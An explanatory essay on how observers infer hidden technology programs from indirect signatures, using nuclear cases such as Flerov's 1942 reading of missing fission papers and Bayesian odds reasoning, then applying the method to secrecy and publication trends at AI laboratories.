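# Inferring hidden technology programs from indirect signatures

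## What a signature is and what an observer wants to learn

In arms control and intelligence work, a signature is a by-product of a program that outsiders can detect without access to the program itself. Examples include the heat from a reactor, a customs record of an unusual purchase, and a run of scientific papers that suddenly stops. Analysts use signatures to study hidden programs, which are technology efforts whose existence, scale or progress the owner conceals from rivals. A publicly known program still counts as hidden if its owner conceals how far it has progressed.

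Two situations call for this kind of inference. In the first, a state may suspect that a rival is building a nuclear bomb. Most of what analysts know about signatures comes from such cases. In the second, a state or company may suspect that a rival is keeping quiet about an artificial intelligence (AI) system better than any its competitors own. This would be a hidden lead, meaning a capability ahead of both what competitors have and what they believe anyone else has. Observers have far fewer settled cases of hidden leads to learn from, so they tend to apply reasoning from nuclear cases, which is only partly sound.

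### Four questions about a suspected program

An observer who finds a trace usually wants to know whether a program exists, how large it is, how far along it is, or whether it is ahead of everyone else's. People conflate these questions, but a trace that answers one may be useless for the others. Georgy Flerov, the Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, had good reason to think a project existed but almost no basis for judging its size. The radioactive debris from the 1949 Soviet test, by contrast, showed how far along the Soviet program was, because it came from a working bomb.

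The size and progress of a hidden program are easier to conceal than its existence. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, every stage of bomb-making can leave signatures, though only a few point at all clearly to a weapon. Iraq and South Africa hid the size and specifics of their programs, but neither hid all evidence that its program existed.

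Experts can disagree about a program's progress even after inspectors have been inside its buildings. In April 1992, after the Gulf War, weapon designers from four nuclear powers reviewed captured Iraqi documents and reportedly concluded that bottlenecks could have held up a working bomb for at least three years. Other experts who knew the inspections thought Iraq could have had a device in 6 to 24 months. Much of the gap arose because the first group assumed Iraq would keep to its existing strategy, while the second assumed it would seize the foreign-supplied reactor fuel then under international inspection and rush to build a bomb. How far along a program is therefore depends partly on its leaders' intentions, which can't be determined from debris or heat.

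A bomb design that fails at any of the main hurdles gives no significant nuclear yield, so a worried neighbour mostly wants to know whether the rival has a design that works. AI capability comes in degrees, so an observer who wants to know whether a rival is ahead has to compare the rival's best system with their own and everybody else's. An unreleased system almost certainly exists, because AI companies announce that they train new systems and some time always passes between the end of training and a public release. The more interesting uncertainty is what that system can do.

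### Why bomb material is hard to make quietly

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it tends to split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Bringing enough of the material together fast enough makes this chain reaction grow explosively. Getting the material is harder than learning the basic principles, which have been public for decades.

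Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually to 80 percent or more for weapons. The two isotopes differ slightly in mass and hardly at all in chemistry, so most methods enrich the uranium only a little at each step and need many steps. In gaseous diffusion, which all five declared nuclear powers developed, a plant pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, and each stage improves the ratio by less than half a percent. Reaching 90 percent takes 3,500 to 4,000 stages. Modern gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, need 40 to 90 stages, though each stage may consist of many machines side by side.

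Making highly enriched uranium takes a large amount of natural uranium. In an illustrative plant from the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, every 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium yields 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 996 kilograms of leftovers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as the quantity that matters for a weapon. Producing that much in the illustrative plant would take over six tonnes of natural uranium.

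How easy an enrichment plant is to detect depends heavily on its method. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, producing roughly 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for a bomb, would take 10 to 15 megawatts with the electromagnetic separators of the 1940s, a little over one megawatt with a diffusion plant, and 50 to 100 kilowatts with centrifuges. The heat signature can therefore differ a hundredfold between methods, and the office warned in 1993 that small, advanced centrifuge plants would be particularly hard to detect from a distance.

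Plutonium offers another route. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, producing about one gram a day for each megawatt of heat. A 30-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time makes about 10 kilograms a year, a little over the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms. The reactor's heat usually goes into a river or the air, and an undeclared reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts should be easy to spot with infrared sensors if it is above ground and away from heavy industry. Workers then have to chop up the intensely radioactive fuel, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. Measurements at an American plant suggested that it might be detectable 10 kilometres away or more.

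The rest of the work is much harder to detect. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb effort, spent $1.9 billion, about half of it on uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, a fifth on plutonium at Hanford, and about 4 percent on weapon research at Los Alamos. Finished weapons are even harder to detect. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds, according to the National Academies, and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, even without shielding.

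### What an AI program needs

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well on its training data and tasks, and running the model means using the finished numbers to answer requests. Both use compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100-equivalents and that the compute behind leading models was growing about fivefold a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips for multiple months.

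These chips sit close together so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of an ordinary data-center cabinet. Air cannot remove that much heat efficiently, so operators pipe liquid over the chips and put large chillers or cooling towers outdoors, where satellites can see them. The usual measure of such a site is IT power, the electricity its computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data center at Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle uses. Some 3,000 people were working on the site in July 2025.

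Epoch AI concludes that a project on this scale is substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. That seems right for the building, but Epoch AI also acknowledges that once a data center is up, outsiders often do not know who is using the compute inside. The chillers look much the same whether the chips are training a record-breaking model or answering customers' questions. For this reason, Baker and colleagues separate the problem of checking that nobody has a hidden data center from that of accounting for how known ones are used.

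An unreleased model is an AI system that its developer has trained and may use internally but has not made public. It is as easy to hide as a stored warhead, because a copy fits on storage drives that one person can carry. Its quality is also hard to infer from the equipment used to make it. Someone who knows the capacity of an enrichment plant can calculate the most bomb material it could make in a year. Knowing how many chips a company has gives a much looser idea of how good its best model is, because better methods and data can get more out of the same chips.

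### Weighing a trace

Suppose an observer has found something. How much should it change their mind? During the Cold War the CIA ran trials of a formal answer, Bayes' theorem, which the agency's analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before considering the new evidence, that the program exists. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often such programs exist. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the program exists than if it does not. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst who thinks troop movements to a border are twice as likely before a war as otherwise enters a ratio of 2 to 1. Participants in the trials judged only this ratio, one item at a time, and a machine kept the running odds, on the theory that people are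 better at judging single items than at combining them.

In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a hidden program, or odds of 1 to 19. A certain trace would turn up with probability 0.8 if the program existed and 0.2 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so finding the trace raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent.

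That figure surprises people because the trace looks like good evidence. Among 1,000 such rivals, 50 would have a program, and 40 of those would show the trace. Of the 950 without a program, 190 would also show it. So 190 of the 230 traces would be false alarms, meaning they come from rivals that have no program. If the observer finds no trace, the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or one quarter, and belief in a program falls to about 1.3 percent. It does not reach zero because ten of the 1,000 rivals would be misses, meaning they have a program but show no trace.

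Changing the two probabilities changes everything else. All the numbers below are invented, and the starting belief is always 5 percent.

| Kind of trace | Probability if program exists | Probability if not | Belief if found | Belief if sought and absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly specific | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17% | 1.3% |
| Common innocent causes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Rare, but hard to explain away | 0.05 | 0.01 | 21% | 4.8% |

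The middle row describes the usual problem with industrial evidence. A program may be almost certain to produce a trace that is still nearly worthless, because so many other things produce it too. The Office of Technology Assessment calls heat a "nonspecific" signature, most useful for tracking when a known plant starts and stops. Fragments of burning uranium-238 at a test range could come from a bomb program or from ordinary anti-tank shells.

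The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on what the observer counts as the innocent alternative. Zlotnick describes a big power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. If the alternative is that nothing is going on, the troop movement is strong evidence of invasion. By then, though, nobody believes that, and the realistic alternative is that the big power is bullying its neighbour without meaning to invade. It would move troops in that case too, so the likelihood ratio drops to about 1 to 1 and the odds of invasion barely change. Someone who sees a rival AI company build a huge data center has the same problem, because a company with no hidden lead might build one to serve a great many paying customers.

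Several weak traces can add up. Two traces with a ratio of 4 each would raise the invented 5 percent to about 46 percent, but only if they are independent, meaning that finding one does not make the other more likely for some innocent reason. A new power line and a new row of chillers at the same site are nearly one piece of evidence. Reports from people bring a further problem, which Zlotnick thought perhaps the hardest. In 1962, an analyst who considered it foolish for Moscow to put missiles in Cuba would also tend to doubt the refugees who said they had seen them. The analyst would then count the prior belief twice, once in the odds and again in judging the witnesses.

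The same arithmetic applies when an observer finds no trace, and the bottom row of the table shows a case where this is weak evidence. If a real program would produce the trace only one time in twenty, the observer should expect to find nothing whether or not the program exists, so the result should hardly change their belief. For example, a satellite search that finds no secret warhead store is almost no evidence that there isn't one. The National Academies conclude that the surest way to find such a store is through a person who knows about it.

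Finding no sign of missing uranium was more informative in South Africa. After the country announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's historical records to recalculate its daily output, and interviewed the staff. Missing uranium should have shown up as a gap in those accounts, and they balanced to within 25 kilograms. This is evidence that none was missing, although 25 kilograms is also the IAEA's threshold for one weapon.

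Owners who want to hide a program will try to make its traces less likely, for instance by putting a reactor underground and disguising its heat. The observer therefore has to estimate how likely the trace would be from a program that is trying to suppress it, and this probability is lower and harder to estimate. A search that finds nothing also becomes less informative with time. Zlotnick points out that a hypothesis about a government's current policy on 15 January is no longer quite the same hypothesis on 15 February, so old evidence loses some of its relevance. With training compute growing at anything like the pace Epoch AI describes, a negative result from a year ago applies to much smaller training runs than the ones that would matter now.

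## Missing papers and missing physicists, 1939–1945

When physicists who have been publishing steadily on a subject with an obvious military use all stop at about the same time, they may be working on it in secret. Flerov drew that conclusion about American fission research in 1942, and he was right. But the missing papers were weaker evidence than his success suggests, because American journals largely stopped publishing fission research in the summer of 1940, when the United States barely had a bomb program to hide.

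### How fission research went quiet

News that neutrons can split uranium reached New York in January 1939, but nobody yet knew whether each split releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep the answer out of print. He had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 had suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists found scientific secrecy an alien idea and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

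Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's new appeal with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to warn Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question, that a cable proposing a halt to publication might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish first. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

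The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, got Fermi to accept a majority vote against publication, and Fermi asked the journal to hold the papers. Szilard thought it was still worth withholding them after the French note, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

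At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. A group in Washington that had detected neutrons from uranium agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that secrecy could work but went along with it.

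Joliot refused to join the pact in early April, for several reasons according to Weart. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. A press agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. A bomb also seemed distant, because everyone was still picturing one made from tons of natural uranium.

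The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April 1939 (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper led to official uranium research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union too.

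When war broke out in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain began to withhold anything remotely military. Americans and Soviets kept publishing, though Szilard was still trying to stop the Americans. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back a paper in which he argued that a reactor would probably work. Then Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group, eventually asked Fermi to do so. In May Louis Turner at Princeton worked out that a reactor would make the element later called plutonium, which he expected to be fissionable. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication as well.

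In June, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen any connection with fission published the first step of the process Turner had described, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. In response, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that they send him every paper touching on fission. His committee reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones, and showed the rest only to a limited number of physicists. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates. Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research without government involvement, while the government's own uranium committee was all but inactive. The *Physical Review* printed Turner's paper in 1946, along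 with the reports on making plutonium that Glenn Seaborg and his Berkeley colleagues had submitted in 1941.

The silence probably did keep useful information from German scientists. They measured carbon for themselves later in 1940, concluded wrongly that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Publishing Fermi's measurement might have corrected their mistake. But the missing papers were themselves a signature that a reader who knew the subject could notice.

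### Flerov reads the journals

In 1940 Flerov was a young physicist in Leningrad, working under Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. He and Konstantin Petrzhak were measuring fission with an extremely sensitive detector, which kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. Uranium nuclei were splitting by themselves. This discovery of spontaneous fission was fundamental, and the *Physical Review* published a note on it that year, but Flerov saw no response from the West. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books says the paper became invisible after publication.

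By then Soviet physicists had good reason to think a bomb was possible. In work still unpublished when Germany invaded in June 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about 10 kilograms of material. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, says they built on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper in 1940 to show the British government that a bomb would take kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons.

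After the invasion Flerov joined the army and trained to service aircraft. In December 1941 he got permission to travel to Kazan, where the Academy of Sciences had moved to escape the Germans, and argued there for resuming uranium research. His audience was interested but made no decision. In his spare time he read what foreign literature he could find, and in early 1942 he noticed that papers on the subject had stopped appearing and that its leading researchers had stopped publishing. He inferred that the Americans had made the work secret because they were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

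His inference rests on four premises:

1. Physicists had been publishing on fission regularly, so a long gap was unlikely to be chance.
2. The papers stopped suddenly, whereas a subject that has run out of interesting questions usually thins out over several years.
3. Many authors vanished at once, and they did not reappear with papers on something else, as they would have if fashion had changed.
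4. The subject had a military use that made it worth hiding.

The fourth premise was well founded. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that it was common knowledge in 1939 that fission might lead to a bomb, although most nuclear physicists thought any weapon would be a job for the next generation. The sudden stop in papers and the missing authors are nearly the same piece of evidence, because when the leading people in a small field all stop writing, papers on their subject stop too.

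The weak point in Flerov's argument is that war can also stop scientists from publishing. Nuclear research in the Soviet Union had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had gone to do war work. Kurchatov was protecting ships against magnetic mines, and Zeldovich and Khariton's paper lay unpublished. An American who applied Flerov's argument to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have concluded that Stalin had a secret bomb project, which he did not have at the time.

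Britain and Germany had been at war since 1939, so the lack of fission papers from either proved little. The United States was neutral until December 1941, but its physicists had stopped publishing on fission about eighteen months earlier. General wartime disruption was therefore a less likely explanation for the American silence than for silence elsewhere, though still a possible one, since American nuclear physicists began moving into radar research in late 1940.

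How strongly the empty journals pointed to a secret project depends on what American physicists would have been doing without one. The odds rule can show this with invented numbers. Suppose that before opening the journals Flerov saw one chance in five that the Americans had a large secret project, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that such a project would empty the journals with probability 0.9. If physicists without a project would have carried on as normal, the probability of empty journals would be tiny, say 0.02. The likelihood ratio is then 45, and his belief rises to 92 percent. If they would instead have scattered to other war work or held papers back as a precaution, the probability of empty journals might be 0.6. The ratio then drops to 1.5, and his belief reaches only 27 percent.

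Flerov could not know which of these innocent explanations to compare with. If he gave one chance in three to physicists being scattered or cautious and two in three to business as usual, the combined ratio would be about 4, and his belief that another country was building an atomic bomb would end up near 50 percent. That would be reason enough to restart a small research program, but it falls well short of the certainty in his letters.

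Breit's committee kept papers out of the journals in 1940 as a precaution. The results might have helped someone build a bomb, but the Americans were not yet building one. President Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser to explore the idea until October 1941. A reader who concluded from the missing papers in autumn 1940 that the Americans were building a bomb would have been wrong, although Flerov correctly drew that conclusion from the same kind of evidence in 1942.

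Flerov had wanted the research to resume before he noticed the missing papers. According to a review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he had already failed to convince colleagues and officials, and the missing papers made him more determined. His earlier view doesn't make the evidence weaker, but it is a reason to check whether he considered radar as another explanation. The surviving accounts of his reasoning don't mention any such alternative.

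### What Flerov's letters changed

In the popular story, Stalin started his bomb project because of this detective work. The journal article *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* gives a strong version, in which Stalin doubted his spies' reports and changed his mind only when Flerov wrote to him in April 1942.

Flerov certainly wrote more than once. The encyclopedia biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* mentions letters in 1941 and 1942 to Kurchatov, to Stalin, and to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science on the State Defense Committee (the small group running the country during the war). Kurchatov received pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb in which two pieces of uranium-235 come together very fast. In the letter to Stalin, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, Flerov warned that once the West had a bomb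 "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. Quotations from these letters need some care, because the historian German Goncharov published an article in 2000 about distorted versions of them. The museum also considers it unclear whether Stalin saw his letter, but Kurchatov and Kaftanov confirmed receiving theirs.

Soviet intelligence had much better information by then. In July 1941 the British government's MAUD committee, set up to check Frisch and Peierls's argument, reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and could be ready in two to three years. A Soviet agent in Britain, almost certainly the civil servant John Cairncross, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody there acted on it. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he sees two reasons. The German army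 was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that might exist in three years was not a priority, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the material from his Cambridge-educated spies seemed too good.

Beria's suspicion could have given Flerov's evidence a special value, because a British agency could forge a report but could hardly have arranged for American physicists to stop publishing just to mislead the Russians. No document shows that anyone in Moscow made this comparison, however, and Holloway points instead to separate information about German work on a bomb, which did reach Stalin. Abram Ioffe, the physicist who founded the institute where Flerov and Kurchatov worked, then drafted a detailed directive, which Stalin signed on 28 September 1942. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, also credit intelligence with turning the Kremlin's attention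 to its own nuclear scientists.

An earlier letter offers another test of the popular story. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, sent in February 1941, Victor Maslov wrote that uranium-235 would probably make an explosive of unheard-of power, that his group in Kharkov had a way to enrich it, and that the country needed a special laboratory at once. He drew mostly on foreign papers, which still contained a lot of fission physics when he and his colleagues were learning from them. Leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticized his proposal, and the letter did not lead to a bomb program. So a physicist's appeal to the top, even with a proposed method, was not enough by itself in peacetime. Flerov could add that a foreign power was already at work, which may be why officials treated his appeal differently.

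The best evidence that Flerov's letters mattered comes from Kaftanov, who later recalled them as one of the essential factors in the decision to resume work. Kaftanov was well placed to know, since he and Ioffe put the proposal to the State Defense Committee in September 1942. But he was describing his own part in a national success, and his recollections did not come out until 1985. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books finds it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

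Flerov demonstrably changed his own circumstances and perhaps the mood among the physicists. Kurchatov thought Flerov's bomb proposal was spectacular, and the army released Flerov for research in June 1942, three months before Stalin's order. Officials consulted several scientists that year without telling them about the intelligence. Those scientists needed an argument that didn't depend on stolen documents, and Flerov had one that anyone with a library could check. It seems fair to credit the spies with making the leadership worry and Flerov with helping the scientists agree, but the surviving evidence doesn't settle how much either mattered.

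Stalin's order was modest. It instructed the Academy to resume its research and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Kurchatov, who soon took charge, doubted that his country could build one in time for the war. In May 1945 he and Beria were asking for another 400 people for his laboratory. Stalin began a crash program only after Hiroshima.

### Were the German physicists still at their posts?

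Britain had the same worry about Germany but could not use missing papers as a test. German scientists had been withholding military research since the war began, so German journals would lack important fission results whether or not anyone was building a bomb. Peierls, by then working on the British project, also looked for missing physicists. He read German physics journals and the lecture lists that German universities continued to print, and checked whether the physicists he knew were still in their usual places. By his own later account, most were, and they were teaching their usual subjects.

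University lecture lists were much better evidence about a large German project than a small one. An effort on the American scale would have drawn physicists out of universities all over the country, so finding them still giving their normal lectures counted strongly against a crash program. It was almost no evidence against a project involving a few dozen physicists, because the lists would have looked much the same, and some professors could have lectured in the morning and worked on uranium in the afternoon. The lists would also miss engineers in industry, who don't teach. American aircraft later sampled the air over Germany for gas from a reactor.

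The victors' findings in 1945 fit that reading. A Soviet mission that included Flerov went to Germany in May and learned that the German project had not got very far. Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German effort involved about 1,000 people. The British held ten leading German scientists at a country house called Farm Hall and secretly recorded them. When news of Hiroshima came on the radio, Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, at first refused to believe the report, and then seemed unclear about how much material an atomic bomb would need.

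So Peierls had been right that Germany was not racing to build a bomb. Germany still had a uranium project, which a reader of lecture lists could have missed entirely. The lists also could not show why the project was small, and historians still disagree about the reason. Some think Heisenberg never did the crucial calculation properly. Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew the answer and hid it, and Holloway describes an intermediate view in which Heisenberg never tried very hard. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious.

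### How much a blank page could tell

American physicists had completely stopped publishing on fission within weeks of June 1940. Fermi's team had a reactor running in Chicago by December 1942, and the Americans then built the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the laboratory at Los Alamos. Throughout this time, a Soviet reader of the *Physical Review* would have found the same absence of fission papers, and so could not have used it to judge the program's size.

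Stopping publication also took very little effort. Breit arranged it by writing letters, without a budget or an official order. An observer who sees that a rival has gone quiet learns that somebody considers the subject worth protecting, but needs other evidence to tell whether that somebody is a worried committee or the manager of an enrichment plant. Withheld research by AI companies is ambiguous in the same way.

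From reading the journals, Flerov could tell Kurchatov only that the Americans were probably trying to build a bomb. In the autumn of 1942, officials showed Kurchatov the British report, which specified a quantity of uranium, a proposed method of enriching it and an estimate of the time needed. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

The missing papers revealed least about technical progress. Flerov proposed a bomb that would fire two pieces of uranium-235 together, a principle that works. In plutonium, however, nuclei split spontaneously so often that the chain reaction begins before the pieces have fully come together, and the bomb fizzles. The Los Alamos physicists responded by designing a bomb that crushes a ball of plutonium inward with explosives. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test and learned of the problem from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born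 physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Flerov had helped discover spontaneous fission, but he could not have inferred from missing papers that it had forced the Americans to redesign their bomb.

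## What publication and hiring reveal about AI laboratories

Leading AI companies disclose much less about their best models than they did in 2020, largely because rivals can copy what they read. Anyone who repeated Flerov's search for gaps in publication today would therefore find them almost everywhere, so one company's silence is weak evidence that it has a hidden lead. A few kinds of silence would still be informative, and companies also leave traces when they hire or lose people.

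### How companies stopped explaining their models

In a long 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3, OpenAI disclosed that the model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that training had taken about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. It also listed the collections of text it had used and the proportions of each. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 consisted mostly of test results and safety work. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

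Google had been more open for longer. Its researchers published the Transformer, the design that GPT models use, in 2017. But Fortune (2026) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had brought in tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

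The most capable systems are now also the least transparent, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Leading laboratories no longer report parameter counts, though HAI notes that outsiders can still estimate training compute.

### Counting papers and scoring disclosure

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. When each institution is credited according to its share of a paper's authors, Google, including DeepMind, published 969 papers, Microsoft 369, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic between 62 and 64 each. Meta's figure is probably too low because the team did not collect papers from Meta's website.

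There is some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. DeepMind may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons, but it had also changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini, Google's flagship AI model. Researchers working on a product write fewer papers even if they aren't withholding any.

Conference papers show a similar decline that began earlier. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of empirical papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded work rose from under 2 percent of AI papers in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020, and that the share has since fallen by about a seventh. It also suggests that some papers are missing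 because large companies no longer need top conferences to get their work noticed and cited.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its training data, the compute it used or how customers use its model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

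The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed, because Wan and colleagues had revised the indicators and added companies that turned out to be secretive. In 2024 every company they scored had submitted its own report, but in 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13, including Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so part of Mistral's drop may be due to its not submitting one.

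Even so, it is hard to explain the scores by hidden technical leads. The three most secretive companies were Mistral, Midjourney, which makes image generators, and Elon Musk's xAI. IBM, which scored 95, and the other high scorers sell mainly to businesses, which presumably ask more questions. AI21 Labs, another high scorer, disclosed in 2024 that its model had used about twice as much compute as GPT-3, but stopped disclosing compute in 2025. That change is not a plausible sign that AI21 had overtaken OpenAI.

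### When silence is normal

The odds rule shows why all this withheld material is such weak evidence of a hidden lead. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a particular company has one. A company with a lead would almost certainly keep its methods secret, say with probability 0.95, but a competitor without one would do so with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, which raises the observer's belief from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a ratio close to 1, because companies without a lead are now so likely to keep their methods secret. Flerov knew far less about what American physicists would have done without a bomb project than observers now know about companies without a lead.

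DeepMind offers a rough check on whether reduced publication signals a coming lead, because its standing changed twice after it tightened its publishing rules. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025, and OpenAI reacted by declaring an internal emergency. By August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones, and some freely downloadable Chinese models were better too. The publishing restrictions continued throughout, so an outsider who took them as a sign of a coming lead would have seemed right for a few months and then been wrong. This is only one company, and nobody outside Google knows what it had not released.

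A gap in publication can also conceal weakness. Former DeepMind researchers said the laboratory had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse than others, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A reader who knows only that papers are missing cannot tell whether the results were embarrassing or valuable.

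### Silences that would still mean something

A sudden stop on one topic would be more informative than general reticence, provided the company had published on that topic often enough for a gap to stand out. OpenAI's 64 papers over five and a quarter years come to about 12 a year. If a quarter of them were on one topic, a typical six months would produce 1.5 papers on it. Assuming papers appear independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in six months is e⁻¹·⁵, about 22 percent, so a gap that long would be unremarkable. Google's 969 papers come to about 185 a year. A topic that made up a twentieth of them would produce between four and five papers in six months, and the chance of none would be about 1 percent.

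So a modern Flerov could watch for this kind of gap in Google's papers, but not in OpenAI's. He would also have to allow for the embargo, which could by itself stop papers on a topic from appearing for six months. The embargo would be enough to explain a gap that ended then, but a longer one would give him reason to look harder.

Flerov saw a whole field disappear from the journals, which is much less likely to happen now. Fission was a small field in 1940, whereas the total number of AI publications is still growing. If one American company stopped publishing on a subject, university groups and Chinese companies would continue.

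The disappearance of named researchers from publications is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Strauss and colleagues point out that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. An author who joins a secretive company usually stops publishing within months, whatever the company has discovered. It would be stronger evidence if several specialists in one narrow subject, from different universities, joined the same employer and none published again, but even that would mostly show what the employer was interested in.

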